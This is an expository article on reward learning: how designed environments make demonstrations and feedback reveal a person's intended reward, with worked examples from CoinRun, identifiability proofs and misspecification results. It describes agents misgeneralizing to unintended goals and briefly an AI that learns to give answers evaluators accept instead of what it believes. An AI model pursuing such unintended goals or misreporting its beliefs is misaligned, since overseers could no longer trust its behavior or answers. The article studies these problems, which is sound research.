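# Designing environments so that demonstrations and feedback reveal the intended reward

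## Why demonstrations in one environment can fit several rewards

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from what the person does, so that nobody has to write the goal down as a formula. But behavior usually has more than one explanation. A commuter who walks past a bakery every morning may like the smell, or the bakery may just be on the shortest way to the station. Watching the commuter walk the same streets for a year won't show which explanation is right, but watching on the first morning after a shortcut opens on another street might. In environment design for reward learning, researchers choose or build situations in which the possible goals lead to different behavior, and then observe what the person does.

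*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) defines an *environment* as a decision problem without its reward. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the *dynamics*, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the agent tries to maximize the total score over time. The *intended reward* is the reward function that captures what the person wants. The learner does not know it, but has a *demonstration*, which is a record of the states and actions of a demonstrator (a person or a program) doing the task. Moving a wall changes the environment but not what the person wants, so the same intended reward can lead to different behavior.

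*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from a policy, or a few demonstrations of it, and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a good policy by trial and error. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that the main difficulty is that many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, since it makes all policies equally good. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

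Amin and Singh object that a second experiment can refute whichever reward the rule of thumb picked. They also set aside harmless differences between rewards, such as doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each, because these never change what an agent does. They call the harmful kind *experimental unidentifiability*, where two rewards lead to the same behavior in the environment the learner has been watching but would lead to different behavior in another.

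Their illustration is a small grid maze in which the agent takes a shortest path to a square x from every square. Its moves fit a reward at x alone, but they also fit an additional, smaller reward at a second square, y, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. When the walls are rearranged, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another arrangement, x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent chooses y over x, which tells the learner something about their relative values. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives a clearer example, a maze with lava and three goal squares. The demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in that maze never reach the other two, however many more the learner requests.

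### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Touching any obstacle in between is fatal.

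Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game, with the coin always next to a wall at the right end. In such levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as well as before. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, a term they took from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them toward a goal nobody intended, even though the feedback during training was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain the problem.

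This agent was not doing IRL, since it received rewards for collecting coins and never saw a demonstration. But Langosco and colleagues compare the two cases because in both, several rewards fit the training situations, and something other than the evidence has to determine which one the system learns. A neural network probably learns whichever goal is easier.

Moving the coin does not automatically make a good test, because a character running right will often bump into a coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent probably picked up most of those coins in passing. A level separates the two goals well only if they lie in different directions.

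When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and a larger share helped further. The share needed varies between environments. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried smaller and larger shares in three grid worlds, drawing the levels at random (*domain randomization*). In one world, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually sits on a dish, about 1% of levels with the cheese off the dish was enough. In the other two, the share had to reach roughly 10%. Their explanation is that when the levels that expose a wrong goal are rare, an agent with that goal loses very little average reward, so training hardly corrects it.

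The variation also has to be large enough. Langosco and colleagues changed a maze task in which the cheese was always in the top right corner so that it could appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until they made the region quite large.

Moving the coin showed that the agent preferred moving right to getting the coin, but the agent might still have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Either goal would have produced the same behavior in both the ordinary levels and the ones with a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a second change to the game by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going, as expected if it preferred moving right.

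### How much one demonstration can tell

Suppose now that a learner watches a person play and has two *candidate rewards* in mind, "get the coin" and "go right". To weigh them it needs a model of how people act on a reward. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better options are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form:

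P(choice | reward) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The value of a move is the reward the person can expect to follow from it, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the move with the highest value. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows toward infinity, the chance of choosing the best move approaches 100%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains this range and the model's known limits as a description of real people. With only two moves available, the person chooses the better one 95% of the time when β times the difference in value is about 2.9.

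The learner's *posterior* is the set of probabilities it gives the candidates after seeing the evidence. Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed move under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Take even prior odds and an ordinary level, with the coin at the right end. The person steps right. Under "get the coin" that move has probability 0.95, and under "go right" it has probability 0.95 as well. The posterior for "get the coin" is

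(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

and the learner is exactly where it began. A thousand more demonstrations multiply both sides by the same numbers a thousand more times.

Now start the character in the middle of a level, with the coin to its left and the end of the level to its right. The person steps left. "Get the coin" gives that move probability 0.95 and "go right" gives it 0.05, so the posterior for "get the coin" becomes

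(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

A second step to the left in another such level raises it to 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0025), or 0.997.

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 19 in the level with the coin on the left and 1 in the ordinary level. If a clumsier player makes the better move only 70% of the time, the ratio falls from 19 to 7/3, and the learner needs seven demonstrations instead of two to become as confident. More demonstrations can therefore make up for a noisy player, but they don't help when the ratio is 1, because the odds never change. A designer who wants demonstrations to reveal the reward looks for levels where the ratio is far from 1. Someone who chooses levels to make an agent more skilled already has the reward, and looks for levels where the agent can learn to earn more of it.

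This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the person makes the better move roughly 95% of the time, even in a level they may find strange. The second is that the learner's list of possible rewards includes the intended one. The posterior of 0.997 comes from comparing only "get the coin" and "go right", so a player who likes going left would produce the same figure.

### Four kinds of evidence

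A demonstration is the most direct thing to ask for in a designed environment. The learner sets up the level and the person plays it. Every route the person could have taken but didn't counts as a rejected option, so a single demonstration can rule out many candidate rewards.

The person can instead judge what an agent does, in ways such as picking the better of two recorded runs, pushing a robot's arm onto a better path, or hitting the emergency stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows Jeon and colleagues in treating all of these as choices between courses of behavior, so the formula above covers them too. Hitting the emergency stop, for example, counts as preferring that the agent freeze where it is rather than carry on.

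Judgments run into the same ambiguity as demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues give the example of two paths across a room, one over a rug and one around it, which both end at the goal. The person's choice between them shows whether the rug matters and is silent about the goal. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also takes the arm further from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the point. They propose to keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects until the motion is acceptable. Path and posture then stay the same, so they drop out as explanations. (Moving the laptop does change its distance to everything else on the table, so some ambiguity can survive.)

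Engineers often write a reward function, and Jeon and colleagues treat it as one piece of evidence among others about the intended reward. Revisions to that function are also evidence. An engineer who has seen only ordinary CoinRun levels might well write "one point for reaching the right end" and find that it works perfectly. After seeing a level where the resulting agent runs away from the coin, the same engineer would rewrite it. Kleine Buening and colleagues summarize a procedure like this by He and Dragan (2021), in which the learner searches for an edge case where the current reward fails, so that the person will correct it.

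Finally, a person can design an environment to test an agent that has already finished training and whose goal is in doubt. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driver's test, with a short set of questions or situations chosen to expose an agent with the wrong values. The permeable wall in CoinRun was an improvised test of this kind.

An agent trained only to find a red cross may have learned to seek red things or crosses, and its behavior in training doesn't show which. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this kind of ambiguity with 108 agents trained to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some on one goal and most on two goals in succession. Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one each agent reached first, over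 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in one of their mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Because the results conflict, it would be unwise to guess which feature a network has learned to pursue without testing it.

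All four kinds of evidence depend on someone recognizing the right behavior, which is not always possible. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that learns from human feedback to answer questions. It might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the human evaluators would accept as true. The two goals earn the same feedback as long as the evaluators are right about every training question, and Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee the honest one. To separate the goals, a designer would need questions that the evaluators get wrong, but on those questions their feedback favors the wrong goal.

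## What is proved about identifying a perfect demonstrator's reward

Demonstrations can fit several rewards even when the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Suppose the demonstrator always acts optimally, and the learner knows the environment's dynamics and can see what the demonstrator would do in every state. Researchers have worked out how much of the reward this learner can recover and how many environments it needs. Real learners work under worse conditions, so the impossibility results carry over to practice better than the guarantees do.

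### Differences that never change behavior

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards *behaviorally equivalent* if they make the same policies optimal in every possible task. A task is an environment plus a known reward for a particular job. For example, a driver who has to park earns the job's reward for getting into the space, but also has a lasting reward that covers things like courtesy to other drivers. The driver maximizes the sum of the two rewards, and the learner tries to infer the lasting one.

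Amin and colleagues prove that two lasting rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. Adding 5 to every state's reward raises every policy's score equally, so the best policies stay the same. Conversely, suppose the two rewards differ by more than a constant, and choose a job whose reward cancels one of them. A person with the canceled reward is then indifferent to what happens, while a person with the other reward still values some state j above some state i. If state i offers a choice between staying and moving to j for good, the first person may do either, but the second always moves.

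If the lasting reward were the only reward, doubling it would not change what the demonstrator does. Here it can, because the demonstrator weighs the lasting reward against the job's reward, which is not doubled. For example, a driver who cares twice as much about courtesy will give up more parking spaces.

When the dynamics never change, many more differences become invisible. The main kind is *potential shaping*. Pick any number v(s) for each state s, and change the reward for taking action a in state s to

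r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. Let γ be 0.9, and let v be 10 in the kitchen of a house and 0 in every other room. Any step into the kitchen now reduces the reward by 9. Being in the kitchen one step later adds 10, which is worth 9 at the time of the earlier step. The two changes cancel, so the kitchen is exactly as attractive as before. Over a whole run, all the changes cancel except v of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999).

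The cancellation holds only while the dynamics stay the same. If a builder changes the house so that the kitchen door opens into the garage, the altered reward still subtracts 9 for going through the door but never adds the 10 afterwards. An agent trained on it would needlessly avoid the garage, while a demonstrator with the original reward would walk through. So a change of dynamics can make a harmless error in the learned reward harmful, but a demonstration under the new dynamics can also expose the error.

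### When the learner chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues call their setting *repeated IRL* because the same person faces many tasks with the same reward. In the version most favorable to the learner, it can choose any task.

The proof uses one simple environment. In every state but one, the demonstrator can either stay there forever or leave for a reference state that has no exit. Adding a constant makes no difference, so the reference state can be treated as worth 0, and every other state is worth between −1 and 1. The learner sets the job's reward separately for each state. If the demonstrator stays in a state, that state's lasting reward and the job's reward there add up to at least 0, and if it leaves, they add up to at most 0.

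This allows a binary search. Take a state whose lasting reward is 0.37, which the learner does not know.

| Task | Job's reward in the state | Sum with 0.37 | The demonstrator | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.13 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.12 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.005 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | 0.0575 | stays | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
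| 6 | −0.34375 | 0.02625 | stays | 0.34375 to 0.375 |
| 7 | −0.359375 | 0.010625 | stays | 0.359375 to 0.375 |

In task 2, for example, the learner subtracts 0.5 and the demonstrator leaves, so the state cannot be worth more than 0.5. After task 7 the learner guesses the middle of the remaining range, about 0.367, which is off by at most 0.008.

Each task halves the range, so an error of at most ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tasks. Amin and colleagues write this as O(log(1/ε)), meaning that the number of tasks grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε). Each additional decimal place of accuracy takes three or four more tasks. The number of states does not matter, so seven tasks would be enough even for a million states. Each demonstration shows the choice in every state, which lets the learner run all the searches in parallel.

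That last step depends on seeing the demonstrator's whole policy. A single run in this environment shows the demonstrator's choice only in the state where the run starts, so a learner that watches single runs would need at least seven for each state. The search also never returns to values it has ruled out. A mistake in task 4 would cause little error, because 0.37 is close to the boundary, but after a mistake in task 1 the learner would search only among negative values.

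The proof changes the job's reward and leaves the environment alone. It is still relevant to environment design because Amin and Singh's earlier paper gives a slightly more complicated proof in which there is no job's reward and the learner changes only the environment.

### When the tasks come from outside

Most learners can't choose their tasks, and in the second version of repeated IRL someone else picks each one, possibly to make the learner fail. The learner proposes a policy, and a human demonstrator objects only if its value is more than ε below that of the best policy. Each objection counts as a mistake by the learner, and the demonstrator then shows what to do.

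Amin and colleagues give an algorithm for this version that treats each candidate reward as a point in a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of unknown values in the reward. The learner encloses all the candidates in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and acts on the reward at its center. That reward scores the learner's policy at least as high as the demonstrated one, but the person's objection shows that the intended reward scores the demonstrated policy higher. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid through the middle, discard the half that disagrees with the person, and fit a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

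With 10 unknown values, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4%. A small region around the intended reward always survives the cuts, so the number of mistakes is limited. The learner can make at most 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For 10 unknown values (d = 10) and a tolerance of 0.01 (ε = 0.01), that is about 1,570 mistakes. This is a worst-case bound, but every algorithm's worst case grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), because whoever picks the tasks can ask about one unknown value at a time, always at the point where the learner has no better than an even chance of being right.

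Choosing the tasks therefore lowers the bound a great deal, since the bound no longer depends on d. It also gives a stronger result, because a learner that has stopped making mistakes may still not know the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it will learn nothing more about the reward. The learner has found the reward to within ε only when no possible task could cause another mistake, and it cannot ensure this without some control over the tasks.

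Amin and colleagues also consider a compromise where the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the job's reward. How accurately the learner can then identify the lasting reward depends on how varied the possible behaviors are. If every action has the same effect, all policies are equally good and the learner can't learn anything about the lasting reward from the demonstrator's choices. Larian and colleagues prove a related theorem about the differences in features that an environment's trajectories can produce.

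All these bounds assume that the person demonstrates a complete policy. Amin and colleagues also analyze the case where the person shows single runs. The person has to begin in the state where the agent went wrong, because a new run from the start might never get there. The learner then combines a batch of runs before each cut, and the bound on mistakes grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), so making ε ten times smaller can raise the bound more than a hundredfold.

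### Two environments and the rank condition

Other proofs define a perfect demonstrator differently, as one who maximizes the reward plus a bonus for choosing actions randomly. The bonus is λ times the *entropy* of the choice, a standard measure of randomness. This demonstrator behaves much like the Boltzmann-rational one. Here, "perfect" means that the demonstrator follows this rule exactly and the learner knows every probability exactly.

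The demonstrator's action probabilities carry more information than a list of best actions because they show how much better one action is than another, in units of λ. One environment is therefore enough to determine the reward up to potential shaping. For any choice of the state values v, exactly one reward fits the demonstrator's policy, so one unknown number per state remains.

If a demonstrator with the same reward also acts under different dynamics, an error in the learned reward goes undetected only if it is potential shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that two environments identify the reward up to a constant when constants are the only such errors. Their condition is hard to check, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a calculation that a computer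 can do directly.

The calculation uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one per environment. In environment 1's columns, each entry is −γ times the probability that taking the row's action in the row's state leads to the column's state, with 1 added if the column's state is the row's own state. Environment 2's columns follow the same rule, with that environment's transition probabilities.

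The *rank* of the matrix is the number of columns left after dropping those that are combinations of the others. With n states there are 2n columns, and the harmless constant makes one of them redundant, so the rank is at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. If the rank is five lower, there are five independent ways to change the reward, besides adding a constant, that neither environment would reveal.

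The condition seems easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank reached its maximum of 35 in all 100 trials. They also tried a grid of 100 cells in which a move goes to a random neighboring cell with some probability. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gave a second environment different enough to satisfy the condition. Observing two demonstrators with different discount factors, one more patient than the other, was also enough in the same grid, without changing the dynamics.

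### What the demonstrator cannot influence

One kind of ambiguity remains however many such environments are used. Suppose the state includes the weather, which depends only on the previous day's weather, and the learner adds a bonus of 3 to the reward on every rainy day. The demonstrator cannot affect the weather, so every policy collects the same expected bonus and the best policy stays the same.

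To write the bonus in the formula for potential shaping, let v be the expected discounted total of all the bonuses to come, including today's. It depends on today's weather but not on what the demonstrator does. Today's v minus γ times tomorrow's expected v equals today's bonus, so the bonus is potential shaping. In a wetter climate v has different values, but the bonus is still potential shaping. Rolland and colleagues use the matrix to prove that a v that does this exists in every environment. Demonstrations from any number of climates therefore cannot reveal whether the person likes rain, though they can reveal whether the person prefers to carry an umbrella when it rains, because carrying one is a choice.

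To learn how much the person likes or dislikes rain, a designer has to let them influence how much of it they get, for instance by choosing between a wet town and a dry one. The result therefore does not contradict the binary search, whose environment lets the demonstrator leave every state that matters.

Often the missing information about the reward would not change which behavior is optimal. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned in two environments leads to optimal behavior in a third exactly when demonstrations from the third could not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. After demonstrations under four different wind patterns, demonstrations under more patterns did not narrow down the reward further. The learned reward was still wrong about the value of the wind, but a policy trained on it was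 optimal under a new pattern. This would no longer be true if the agent could control the wind. More generally, an AI system that can influence things its demonstrators could not may act on a part of the reward that their behavior never revealed.

It can also help to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features with unknown weights. This rules out a bonus for rain unless some combination of the features produces it. Rolland and colleagues demonstrate the benefit with a textbook model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so an unrestricted reward would need a rank of 799, but the rank is only 552. When they limited the reward to a weighted sum of the company's output, remaining capital and new investment, the learner recovered all three weights exactly, with not even an additive constant left undetermined.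 This worked because the true reward was a weighted sum of those features. If a designer leaves out something the person cares about, the learner may still arrive at a unique but wrong reward.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, also rely on assumptions instead of extra environments. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because a different reward could apply at every step. One method looks for the reward that changes the fewest times. It works backward from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behavior in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this method finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. A second method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, but solves that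 problem only approximately.

Both methods choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. Like Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, they can pick the wrong reward, and only a new environment or outside knowledge would reveal the mistake.

### Why slightly different environments are not enough

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In practice, the learner has a limited number of demonstrations and can only estimate the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly relying on an estimate can fail, using an example with just two states (0 and 1) and two actions (also 0 and 1). The intended reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

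In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount δ. The rank is 3, the maximum for two states, for any nonzero δ, however small. The learner could therefore identify the reward if it knew both policies perfectly.

But suppose the learner infers the intended reward multiplied by −1, so that it prefers state 0. This reward fits the demonstrator perfectly in the first environment, because no action makes any difference there. In the second, it fits almost perfectly, with an error proportional to δ.

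The mistake shows up in a third environment, where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0 and action 1 takes it to state 1, which it can never leave. (The paper's formula swaps the states, but the published loss matches this version.) An agent with the intended reward usually moves to state 1 at once, while an agent with the reversed reward has about a 96% chance of staying in state 0 at each step. Averaged over the two possible starting states, the second agent loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the bonus for randomness.

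If δ is 0.01, preventing this would have taken more demonstrations than almost anyone could collect, even though the reward is identifiable. A demonstrator with the intended reward chooses action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and one with the reversed reward does so about 49.8% of the time. Each choice therefore changes the learner's odds by less than 1%, and the learner would have to watch roughly 130,000 choices to tell the two rewards apart with 95% reliability.

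Rolland and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness when the learner has to estimate the dynamics. Small errors in the estimates can change the matrix's rank, so the researchers require the matrix to pass the test by a safety margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are.

Their measure is geometric. If each possible reward is a point in space, the changes that count as potential shaping in each environment form a flat surface, like a plane. The rank condition holds when the surfaces for two environments meet only along the line of harmless constants. *Principal angles* measure how steeply the surfaces cross. The first angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain that line. The second is the smallest angle between the surfaces once that line is set aside, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.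 In the two-state example, the second angle shrinks toward zero along with δ.

The reason the angle matters is familiar from navigation. A sailor can find the ship's position by taking bearings on two lighthouses and drawing the two lines on a chart. If the lines cross at a right angle, a small error in either bearing barely moves the crossing point, but if they are nearly parallel, the same error can move it by miles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of this type that holds for every possible new environment:

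loss in the new environment ≤ C × ε / sin²(θ/2)

Here θ is the second principal angle, ε is the most that either demonstrator seems to lose when judged by the learned reward, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

An experiment tested the idea in a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and another an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and the angle larger. With the same number of demonstrations, stronger winds also made the learned reward closer to the true one. The learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings.

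The guarantee is too weak to use. The constant C contains the factor exp(2RH/λ), where R is the largest possible reward and H is 1/(1 − γ). With R and λ equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. It also grows as λ falls and the demonstrator becomes more predictable. A very predictable demonstrator almost never takes the worse actions, so the learner sees which action is best but has little evidence of how much worse the others are. The bound covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when a better one is possible. The useful part for a designer is probably the angle, which a computer can calculate before anyone gives a demonstration.

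A second theorem shows that a reward learned in only one environment still works in new environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original's, as measured by the largest principal angle. But the environments where a learned reward is safest to reuse are also those where another demonstration would reveal the least about the reward.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) have since shown that error can fall faster with more demonstrations than earlier theory suggested. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features. Earlier bounds on the error in how well the learned reward explains the demonstrator shrank with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs cut the bound by a factor of 10. The same increase cuts the new bound by a factor of 100. They also prove a similar rate for the squared error in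 the weights, and show that in some settings no method can do substantially better.

However, they measure errors in the weights by their effect on behavior in the environment where the demonstrations took place. An error with no effect there counts as zero, so even unlimited runs may not remove it. The same paper extends earlier identifiability results from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones, such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

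### When the answer is too hard to compute

A learner could have all the evidence it needs and still be unable to work out the reward in any reasonable time. If public-key encryption is secure, there is an environment where this happens even though only one bit of the reward is unknown. Nobody has proved that public-key encryption is secure, but most of online security depends on it.

In a simplified version, the demonstrator receives two secret bits in each round and has to publish one of them. Some demonstrators prefer to publish a 1 and others a 0, and this preference is all that the learner has to find out. A hidden coin flip decides what the secret bits are. In half of the rounds they differ, and the demonstrator publishes the preferred one. In the other half, both are the bit that the demonstrator does not want, and the demonstrator has no choice but to publish it. The learner therefore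 sees 1 and 0 equally often, whichever the demonstrator prefers. The bit that stayed secret would show which rounds offered a real choice, but it is encrypted. With unlimited computing time the learner could break the encryption and read off the preference. In any feasible time it can do hardly better than guess. (The full version adds an opponent who punishes predictable choices, so that the demonstrator cannot give the preference away through some other habit.)

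Critics answer that this environment is adversarial, and that many problems with terrible worst cases are manageable in practice. Supporters reply that a guarantee requires specifying which realistic environments don't have such worst cases, and that nobody has done so. They suspect that in a typical environment a learner can get some of the important information about the reward but not all of it, though they haven't proved this either.

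The argument is strongest against a learner that can only watch. It fails if the learner can sometimes take the demonstrator's place without the environment reacting to the switch, because the learner can then act on each preference in turn and compare the results. A designer can avoid the problem even more simply by building an environment where both bits are public.

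## What is proved when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The proofs about perfect demonstrators assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behavior. Nobody has a complete account of how people do this, so a learner that watches people always has a model of them that is somewhat wrong, a problem called *misspecification*. Some proofs about misspecification have very pessimistic results and others have fairly reassuring ones, mostly because the proofs differ in which rewards the learner can consider.

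### Wanting and planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward paired with a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and blind spots. The learner sees only the resulting policy.

Suppose a player in CoinRun walks straight to the coin. One explanation is a reward of 1 for the coin and a perfect planner, which always picks the policy with the highest total reward. A reward of −1 for the coin and a planner that always picks the policy with the lowest total reward would produce the same behavior, since the two reversals cancel. The same construction works for an imperfect planner, because one can always define a reversed planner that picks, for each reward, the policy the original would pick for its negative.

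A planner that ignores the reward and always follows the same policy is compatible with any reward, including one that is zero everywhere. So without some restriction on the planner, every reward fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best one, to show that whatever an AI system does while it knows nothing about the reward, its regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward.

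The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the sign-flipped explanation is about as short as the original. The script does well too. Any explanation generates the policy when a computer runs it, so a program for the policy alone never needs to be much longer than the shortest explanation. A planner that follows that policy as a script, with a reward of zero, adds almost nothing. (All this assumes a programming language that can express such steps briefly.)

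They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one, but they have no proof. Their evidence is that judgments about what counts as a bias differ between cultures, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A program for the reasonable explanation would have to specify an answer to each of these questions. Critics reply that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available, as the laws of physics may be for what physicists observe.

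The critics may be right about the script, but their reply does little to rule out the sign-flipped explanation. This preference for simplicity usually halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program length. If reversing the signs adds two bits to the program, the learner favors the intended reward by only 4 to 1.

### Whether more environments break the tie

No demonstration can improve those odds. In the level where the coin is on the left, a Boltzmann-rational player who wants it steps left with probability 0.95. The formula for that probability multiplies β by the value of each move. If both change sign, the product stays the same, so a player who dislikes the coin and has a negative β also steps left with probability 0.95. The ratio between the two probabilities is 1 in this level and in any other level a designer could build.

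A new environment can refute a script written for the old ones, because the script will probably be wrong about the new one. But a longer script that covers both the old and new environments will fit again. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers this case, since any number of environments can be joined into one large environment that starts by sending the person to one of them at random.

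An assumption about the planner breaks the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because observation alone cannot establish them. A very weak one may be enough. For example, if the learner assumes that people usually walk toward something they want when it is three steps away in plain view, β must be positive, which rules out the sign-flipped explanation. The learner can then use behavior in harder levels to find out how the person's planning goes wrong. A designer can help by including situations so easy that the assumption is hard to doubt. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a different approach and learns the link between behavior and reward from data.

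### Errors that leave the reward intact

Most learners assume a particular model of how the demonstrator plans. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far the demonstrator can depart from that model before the learned reward goes wrong. Their learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy in one environment. They judge the learned reward by two standards: whether it makes the same policies optimal as the intended reward does, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

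| The learner assumes a demonstrator who is | The optimal policies are right if the demonstrator | The whole ranking is right if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any positive β |
| entropy-maximizing | meets a condition with no simple description | is entropy-maximizing, with any positive λ |
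| optimal | fits the model exactly and takes every optimal action | (no guarantee, even without errors) |

The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore the most forgiving, but the difference between the two standards matters when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, worth 3, 2 and 1. The commuter takes the best route 50% of the time, but out of habit takes the worst one 30% of the time and the middle one 20%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality correctly infers which route is best, but wrongly ranks the worst route above the middle one. The mistake does no harm until roadworks close the best route. Watching the commuter during the roadworks might not correct the mistake, because the same habit would still favor the worst route.

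Confusing the two noisy models can also cause errors. For example, one door might lead to a room with a reward of 1 and a single thing to do, and another to a room with a reward of 0.9 and ten equally good things to do. An entropy-maximizing demonstrator with λ = 1 values the random choice among ten options at an extra 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so it picks the second door about 90% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality would conclude that the second room has the higher reward.

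### Small errors about the discount factor or the dynamics

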